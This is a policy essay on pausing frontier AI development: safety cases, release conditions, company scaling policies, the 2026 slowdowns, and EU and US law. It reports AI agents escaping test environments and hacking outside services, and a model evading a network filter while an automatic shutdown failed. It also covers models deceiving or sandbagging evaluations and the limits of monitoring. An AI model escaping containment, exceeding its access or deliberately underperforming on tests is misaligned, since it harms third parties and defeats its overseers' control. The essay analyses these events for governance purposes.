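A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can be deadly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as part of development. Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to agree on how to red-team safety cases, or attack them to find weaknesses, by the time anyone first uses the models those cases cover.

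In the example, the company might argue that its monitor covers everything the model does and catches 99 percent of attempts at sabotage, and that staff will shut the model down after any attempt. The evidence could be activity logs, trials with planted sabotage and shutdown drills. A reviewer would have to check how these claims combine. If staff shut the model down the first time they catch it, there is a 1 percent chance that an earlier attempt succeeded. If they just correct the model and let it continue, and it makes 200 attempts, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

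Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to halting development only when auditors find a company's case for deploying a model unconvincing. He compares this to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. This approach also fails to address other dangers, such as thieves stealing a company's new training methods and using them harmfully, which could happen even if the company never built a dangerous model.

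Requiring a safety case before training would bring the decision forward, but the company would have to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. It could make one case for starting the run and update it at fixed points during training, which would have given the company in the example a reason to stop on June 1. Protecting the company's training methods from theft would still require a separate security requirement.

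A monitoring milestone, such as the successor to written-reasoning monitors that Pachocki suggested, concerns a method of control rather than a particular model. Once anyone reached it, the pause could end and every developer could cross the agreed limit. But the new method might work on the models its inventors tested and fail on the more capable ones that follow. Setting a new milestone for each limit would reduce this risk. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested something similar, with safeguards required before each successive threshold.

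An auditor's finding takes the decision away from the developer, but its value depends on the question the auditor must answer. An auditor can often establish that a company has installed a monitor and runs it all the time, but may be no better able than the company to tell whether the monitor would catch a model much more capable than any before it. A release condition that requires only that the safeguards exist could therefore end a pause before anyone knows whether they are good enough.

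A legislature or a company's board can vote on how much risk is acceptable, which technical evidence can't settle, but the vote can't show that a model is safe. One sensible division would be for auditors to report the facts and for elected officials to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The default matters a great deal if lawmakers deadlock. A deadlock prolongs the pause if they must vote to resume work, but ends it if they must vote to extend the pause.

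Some conditions for ending a pause concern society's ability to respond rather than the model itself. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks developers should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the slowdown would last until the world has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. This condition may be easier to meet than proof that a superhuman system is safe, but it would allow work to resume before such proof existed.

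### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

The 1970s pause in biology that the Future of Life Institute cited as a precedent had set conditions for ending. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses into them. The altered bacteria might have escaped and spread disease.

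The letter also called for an international conference, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. Riskier experiments required special laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

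The original condition was vague, and scientists met it mainly by finding ways to contain the bacteria. They still knew little about the hazards, and acknowledged in the conference statement that early estimates of risk would be partly intuitive. The scheduled conference gave them a time and place to agree on safeguards, so the halt did not lapse automatically or continue until someone proved the work harmless.

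AI developers would find this harder to copy. The biologists paused a short list of experiments, mostly in universities, before a large industry depended on them. They could also weaken the bacteria and still learn what they wanted, whereas weakening an AI model makes it less useful to its developer. The hazards later seemed smaller than many had feared, so the episode doesn't show whether such a pause would work against a severe danger.

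### Conditions that are too hard or too vague

Critics can object that a pause is really a ban if its release condition can't be met. Westover thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If he is right, an honest auditor who required such a case would have to reject every model that capable. Even a temporary halt could do harm. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position.

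In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that a halt is unlikely to last forever because people won't forget about a technology with such great benefits. She compares the worry to refusing water while on fire for fear of never getting warm again. This is a good reply to the idea that society would lose interest. It is less convincing about regulators, who may keep a rule in place because the public would blame them for an accident but not for a cure that nobody discovered.

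Supporters of a conditional pause can also accept that it might become a ban in practice. If no one can show that a dangerous model is safe, that is a reason not to build it yet. Supporters should acknowledge this possibility when they propose the rule, and they can schedule regular reviews where experts replace an impossible test with a feasible one that gives similar protection.

A pause with a vague end condition can end under pressure. The Straits Times reported, for example, that Anthropic said it would extend its pretraining delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. No outsider can say how much progress should satisfy it. Investors and competitors also gain more influence with each month of delay over a decision that has no fixed standard.

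Whoever writes the rule can make it more resistant by choosing the test, the passing score and the judge before the pause begins, and by keeping work paused until the judge approves. In the example, the condition could be that the monitor catches at least 99 percent of planted sabotage attempts in a trial run by an outside team. But the team's attempts might be cruder than the model's own, so the company could pass and still be unsafe. The judge should therefore be able to refuse approval because of a danger the test missed, but should have to publish the reasons and say what evidence would resolve the problem.

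## What developers did when their thresholds were reached

A good release condition is useless if the developer never stops. Promising to stop is easy while every model is far below the threshold. By the time a model reaches it, the developer has customers waiting, expensive chips to keep in use and rivals close behind. A commitment is credible if the developer will still have a reason to keep it then.

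Suppose two companies each have a model near a dangerous threshold. If both pause, each is worth 8 (the numbers are invented). If both continue, the higher chance of a disaster reduces that to 4. If only one pauses, it falls behind and is worth 2, while the other is worth 10. Each company gains 2 by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with 4, although both would prefer 8. A promise to pause changes the outcome only if breaking it costs the company more than 2, through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or resignations.

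Some common clauses let a company escape that penalty. A developer that judges for itself whether a model has reached the threshold can decide that it hasn't. If the policy makes an exception for when a rival goes ahead, both companies in the example could still pause, but only if each could see that the other had stopped. A third company that never promised anything could release them both by going ahead. A developer that can amend its policy can remove the promise before a model reaches the threshold, without technically breaking it. Companies do need some right to amend, because the early thresholds were rough guesses.

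### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic revised the policy once in 2024 and twice in 2025.

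Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause scaling or delay deployment when a model's capabilities outpaced the company's safety measures. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to do so. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with some outside review, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The appendix covers the two situations in which the company still promises to delay.

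Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its policy, quoted by PC Gamer, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Los Angeles Times reports that the company also cited a political shift away from safety and toward competitiveness and economic growth.

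One of Anthropic's board members defended the change by contrasting it with being tied "to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens when he heard them sing. This is the classic example of a credible commitment, which works because the person who made it can't back out later.

Anthropic is right that a company that pauses alone may lose a lot and reduce the total risk only slightly. Its case is stronger if its presence makes other companies safer. Amodei claims it does, through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But if good practices spread this way, a firm promise to pause might have spread too, and the decision to drop such a promise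 might also spread.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic can't.

Critics also point out that Anthropic had competitors in 2023. If the pledge had always depended on what those competitors did, the company could have said so in the policy. METR proposed such an escape clause a week after Anthropic published its pledge. Anthropic can reply that it had reason to expect more help from governments than it got. That explains why it changed its mind, but a promise that depends on help from governments is much weaker than the one its supporters thought it had made.

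Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its pledge, because in the month it dropped the pledge, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was an honest revision of a rule that had become hard to apply, or whether the company used its right to amend the rule to escape a burdensome promise.

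Anthropic published four more versions of its policy by July 8. Amendments can also make a policy stricter. In version 3.2, dated April 29, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

### OpenAI and Astra

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI reached a threshold that required it to act. After several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

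OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at this level, so OpenAI announced the next day that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. Other work on the model continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

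Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first. It had also begun to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

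On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical level. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer whose browser opened a malicious page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

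In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This isn't the overall chance of misuse, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also has classifiers that can block what the model fails to refuse. But it shows why the company couldn't rely on refusals alone. When the release began on September 3, OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

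This is the best example so far of a capability threshold working as intended. OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, acted before it was certain, and delayed its own product against its commercial interest. Someone cynical about letting developers judge their own thresholds wouldn't have expected that.

But OpenAI had settled only the "if" half of its if-then commitment in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) called for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but did not define what counted as sufficient. The company worked out many of the detailed security requirements in July and August 2026, while the work was paused. On August 7, nobody outside the company could have said what would end the pause. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI decided for itself that it had done enough.

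### The slowdowns of 2026

The Astra announcement came soon after a breach that had already stopped some of OpenAI's work. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened, while Sanders's office put the delay at nearly two weeks.

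The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical for cyberattacks, so at least one of the models was below the threshold that would have required protection during development. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack.

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organizations. It later paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

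OpenAI stopped again in September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model, while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, got past a weak network filter on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an expected automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, which shows that a company can fail to stop on time even when it wants to.

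OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. After the agents reached the live internet, OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. It told the public about the restart on October 23, so outsiders could not object for three weeks.

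The table lists the slowdowns of 2026 by what triggered them. Slowdowns here include partial stops and delayed releases as well as full halts in training.

| Developer | Date | What stopped | What set it off | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | Internal use of a new model built for long tasks | Incidents during internal use | Unclear | Rebuilt monitoring and tests based on the incidents |
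| OpenAI | July | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face breach | Varied | New controls, applied to one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical level | Two weeks | More secure training systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Announced August 18 | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two causes | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place |
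| OpenAI | August 7 | Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | Astra's possible Critical level | Varied | Move to more secure systems |
| Anthropic | Announced August 31 | Some training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI | September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model's unauthorized internet access | 11 days | Attack tests and repairs |
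| OpenAI | September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior | No end reported | None reported |
| Anthropic | By December | General release of new frontier models | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Continuing | Requires better classifiers |
| Anthropic | Announced November 30 | Pretraining of the next model | Higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Requires satisfactory safety progress |

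For the first stop in the table, OpenAI rebuilt its safety system to monitor whole sequences of a model's actions. It also turned the failures it had observed into tests and found that models that did better on them behaved more safely in use.

### Why incidents set off more stops than thresholds

A capability threshold alone set off only one of the ten slowdowns, the August restrictions on Astra, and thresholds contributed to two more. Incidents alone set off four. The other three happened because a company judged that its safeguards, or a model's behavior, weren't good enough. The Hugging Face breach accounts for three rows, but counting each episode once still gives four incidents and one threshold.

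Very few thresholds require a halt, so a developer that keeps working after reaching one isn't necessarily ignoring it. Anthropic decided in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, but its policy doesn't automatically require a delay at that point. OpenAI reached one threshold that required safeguards during development, and it paused the work that lacked them.

The larger problem is that capability thresholds cover only part of the danger. A test of hacking skill can show that a model could break into another company, but not that someone has misconfigured a network filter or that nobody is watching a particular set of agents. OpenAI's earlier monitoring, for example, had not covered all of its training and testing with tools. Incidents led to so many stops because they expose these weaknesses.

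Incidents are also harder to dispute. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, whereas a company can decide in private that a model is just below a threshold. Publicity may also distort the table, because a developer that stops after a public scandal has a reason to announce it, while a slowdown after a worrying test might never become known.

Developers could write rules for incidents in advance, as they do for capabilities. One rule might be that whenever a model reaches a system outside its test environment, all similar runs stop until an outside reviewer confirms the repair. Even a small escape that monitors catch early could start a halt. But such a rule would penalize developers for looking carefully. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching old records, and it might have searched less hard if each discovery meant a long halt. The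 rule should therefore be harsher on incidents that a developer reports late than on those it finds and reports promptly.

In every case where it is clear what ended a pause, the developer itself decided that work could resume. OpenAI admits that future models may find other gaps in the protections it judged sufficient in October. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the separate weaknesses they found in their summer pilot.

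### How much the stops cost

Companies rarely reveal how much a pause sets them back, but time lost relative to rivals is a rough measure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company has a three-month lead, an 11-day halt uses up about 12 percent of it and a six-week halt nearly half. These are upper limits, since other research continued during both pauses.

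Anthropic's delay is the stronger evidence of willingness to stop, because Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident caused it. The company announced the delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, so it now has public shareholders who may dislike delays. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

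But Anthropic chose the delay after removing the promise that might have required it to delay. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and occasionally has little choice. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, suggests a better test of its sincerity, in which someone writes the strong federal bill Amodei describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports the bill. A law would still bind the company next year, when stopping may be more expensive.

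### Lines that people would have drawn in 2020

Developers can move a threshold by amending their policy. A threshold that nobody wrote down can also move as people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them. Some critics therefore propose retroactive if-then commitments, under which developers would act as if they had made sensible promises several years ago.

Suppose a rule written in 2020 had required AI development to pause if a model deceived people or only pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close enough that people dispute whether they have. Even the disputed cases would justify a pause on the view that development should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous. The pause would last until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and developers had put them in place.

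Once a model has crossed a threshold and nothing terrible has followed, a developer can easily persuade itself that the threshold was never important. Asking what rule people would have accepted before anyone had money at stake helps guard against this, and such a rule may be fairer than one written by a company with a finished model to sell.

Nobody can know what people would have promised in 2020, so critics can imagine whichever promises suit their argument. Some worries from that period now look excessive. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's chatbots, for about nine months because it feared misuse. A rule based on that fear might have stopped the field when a pause would have prevented little harm, and kept researchers from studying the more capable models that followed. The proposed condition for ending a pause is also weak, because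 safety researchers may never agree.

Under a more modest version, developers would explain what they have learned that makes an old threshold obsolete. This is easy for GPT-2, because people have used much stronger text generators for years without the disaster OpenAI feared. It is harder for a threshold such as "stop if AI agents break into another company". OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face breach, but about two months later a model in training got onto the internet without permission.

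## How company policy, audits and national law work as layers

During the September escape, OpenAI ran the monitor, the shutdown and the review, and decided on its own when to resume. Layering adds checks by other people, so that they can catch one organization's mistake. The extra checks add more protection if the same problem doesn't make them all fail.

### When several checks are better than one

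Suppose a company's safety team, an outside auditor and a regulator each miss 20 percent of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous model gets past all three only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose all three rely on the same evaluation, which fails to reveal the danger in 10 percent of cases. All three reviewers miss the danger in those cases. In the other 90 percent, each still makes its own mistakes 20 percent of the time. The share of dangerous models that get through is:

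0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

This is about 10.7 percent, or 13 times as many as before. The table shows the effect of adding another reviewer, or another evaluation that also misses 10 percent.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers, one shared evaluation | 10.7% |
| Four reviewers, one shared evaluation | 10.1% |
| Three reviewers, two independent evaluations | 1.8% |
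| Three reviewers, two evaluations that share half their misses | 5.8% |

A second evaluation helps a lot if it fails in different cases from the first, but a fourth person reading the same test results adds almost nothing. However, a model that deliberately does badly on one test may do the same on the other, as in the last row. Incident reports, internal records and interviews with staff are less likely to fail in the same cases as a test.

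Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they want the same outcome. The company wants to sell the model, the auditor wants the company to hire it again, and the government may want its country's companies to beat foreign rivals. All three then have a reason to read an ambiguous result as reassuring. A layered system therefore needs separate evidence and at least one reviewer that gains nothing from a release.

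More layers can also cause more needless halts. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models, and any of them can stop work, they will stop 27 percent of safe models. Requiring all three to agree would cut that to 0.1 percent, but if each reviewer catches 80 percent of dangerous models, 49 percent of the dangerous ones would get through. Whoever designs the system has to decide which reviewers can stop work on their own.

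### What a government can do when a model crosses a threshold

A law can require a developer to report that a model has crossed a threshold, require safeguards, fine the developer or order it to stop. Most existing rules use the milder measures.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risk, so the Commission needn't depend on the provider for evidence.

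Article 93 of the Act comes closest to a power to pause. It lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 93 doesn't mention training. So the Commission could have a model withdrawn from the EU market while its developer continued training the next one in the United States.

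California's SB 53 relies on the developer's own policy. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large frontier developers must publish and implement a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. CalMatters' digest of the law says the state also collects confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, which gives it evidence about models that outsiders can't test.

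SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises binding. A California Legislature analysis lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty. If a company's framework promised to pause at a threshold and the company did not pause, the state's attorney general could sue. But a company that had promised only to "strongly consider" pausing, as Anthropic does in many cases, could continue without violating its framework, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

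The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised 81,000 times that amount when it went public in November. A fine this size may embarrass a developer but is far too small to outweigh the commercial gain from continuing while rivals pause.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed this ban, and lawmakers replaced much of the text with language similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes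 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

At the federal level, the instruments are voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its promise of four "layers of controls and audits":

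- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Three of these layers are inside the company. The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. If the auditor and the board committee mostly see what the internal team shows them, the four layers have the same evidence as well as the same incentives.

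Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the Accord's message as "police yourselves", though the Accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

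| Instrument | Report | Safeguards | Maximum fine | Power to order a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can remove a model from the EU market; no express power to stop training |
| California SB 53 | Safety incidents; risks from internal use | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | None stated |
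| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | Publish safety protocols | $1 million, then $3 million | None stated |
| White House Accord | Reports to a board committee | Internal controls and outside audits | None | None |

Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold for automated research, but keeps training it without adequate safeguards. California may learn of the danger through a confidential summary, but it can fine the company only if the company has broken the law or its own framework. The EU's power to remove the model from the market doesn't help yet, because the model isn't on sale there. Under the Accord, the company's board committee should make sure the problem is fixed, and it could choose to stop the training. None of the four instruments expressly lets a public official stop the training.

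A state attorney general might ask a court for an order under broader laws against unlawful business practices, but that would be slow and uncertain. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require companies to pace development, and could set this up quickly. That may be true in practice, but a company facing huge losses would probably challenge the order, and a court would be more likely to uphold one based on a clear statute.

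### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei's essay of November 30 proposes such a statute. It goes well beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei had argued in June that the risks had arrived and that frontier models should go through technical testing, as airplanes do. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative site, includes a detailed summary of his five principles:

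- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, after a defined administrative process.
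- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with access like an employee's. They could come from the government or from licensed private organizations.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each one. It would block models that were too capable for their safeguards, even if no harm was imminent.

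Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, as the agency. He prefers blocking models to capping computing power. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that auditors would stage cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their model weights.

Two of the principles would give officials a power that the existing instruments lack, which is to stop training. The testing rule depends on a judgment that the risk is unacceptable, while the pacing rule depends on a capability threshold and missing safeguards, which are easier to check.

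These powers would add less protection if they all depended on the same people. A private evaluator could test a company's models, work inside the company and advise the agency on thresholds. If that evaluator misunderstood a danger, three of the five principles could fail together. The agency would be more likely to catch the mistake if it wrote some of its own tests and had staff who could run them.

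CAISI would need to grow to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a different proposal, in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. Suppose CAISI finishes 60 percent of its evaluations in time and recognizes 80 percent of the dangerous models it tests. It would identify only 48 percent of all dangerous models before release, and developers could still release those.

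The institute also questions whether governments need to create a new industry of private assessors. With only about five frontier companies to examine, a government team might be faster and more independent. But the government would have to compete with those companies for staff.

### Federal law and state law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the main pending federal bill on transparency and audits for frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Like the Sanders and Casar ban, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

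The bill has become part of a dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them go further. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force, but she has not released the full text.

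Congress has already rejected a proposal to preempt state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. LawAI argued that a new moratorium would probably have to come with substantive federal rules to win enough Democratic votes in the Senate.

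Supporters of a single federal rule worry about cost. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) warns that 50 competing regimes would increase compliance burdens and hold back innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is a poor measure of what it costs to comply with state law.

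More rules may also fail to produce better information. In Reason, the technology policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt argues that 50 state transparency laws could "actually make models less legible". He has a point, because if 50 states each require a developer's own risk assessment in a different format, 50 regulators will read the same assessment and can all miss the same danger. So far, though, the two main state laws on frontier models are fairly similar. New York changed its definition of a covered model to match California's.

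Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, published a constitutional argument that only the national government may regulate frontier AI because the technology threatens national security. A pathogen made with AI's help in Nevada could spread to California. This is a good reason for federal rules, but it doesn't show that states should have none when Congress has failed to act.

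Hung (2026) defends a cooperative arrangement in which states can experiment and respond to local needs. States also have their own incentives. A federal government that wants to win an AI race might ignore a violation that a state attorney general would take to court. An extra state law is therefore most useful when the state can gather its own evidence or enforce a rule that the federal government neglects.

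Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier safety, where he would allow only very narrow preemption of state law, but he sees more room for national rules on subjects such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. That compromise would reduce conflicting rules while keeping the states' check on the most dangerous models.

### Liability as a separate layer

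A lawsuit can uncover evidence that auditors and regulators never saw, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Injured people and their lawyers also have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Amodei would keep fault-based liability, under which a company pays when it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care, and add regulation to it.

If obeying the regulator protected a company from lawsuits, a regulator that approved a dangerous model by mistake would also block the victims' claims. Keeping liability as a separate layer lets a court consider whether the company knew about a danger that the official test missed.

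Liability can't take the place of a pause. It usually comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $15 billion, so even a perfectly functioning court would leave it with too little reason to be careful.

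### Antitrust law and agreements between developers

Developers could try to agree on limits without waiting for legislation. In the earlier example, two companies both continued because neither could trust the other to pause, and a binding agreement would solve that problem. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to withhold products. A joint pause on new models could let the companies charge more for old ones, even if they only wanted to reduce the risk.

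Claiming a safety benefit may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit development. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court rejected the claim that competition itself was harmful. Companies have more freedom to develop common tests or warn each other about dangerous behavior, because neither activity limits how fast anyone can build. An agreement to adopt Pachocki's common limits on perplexity would be legally riskier.

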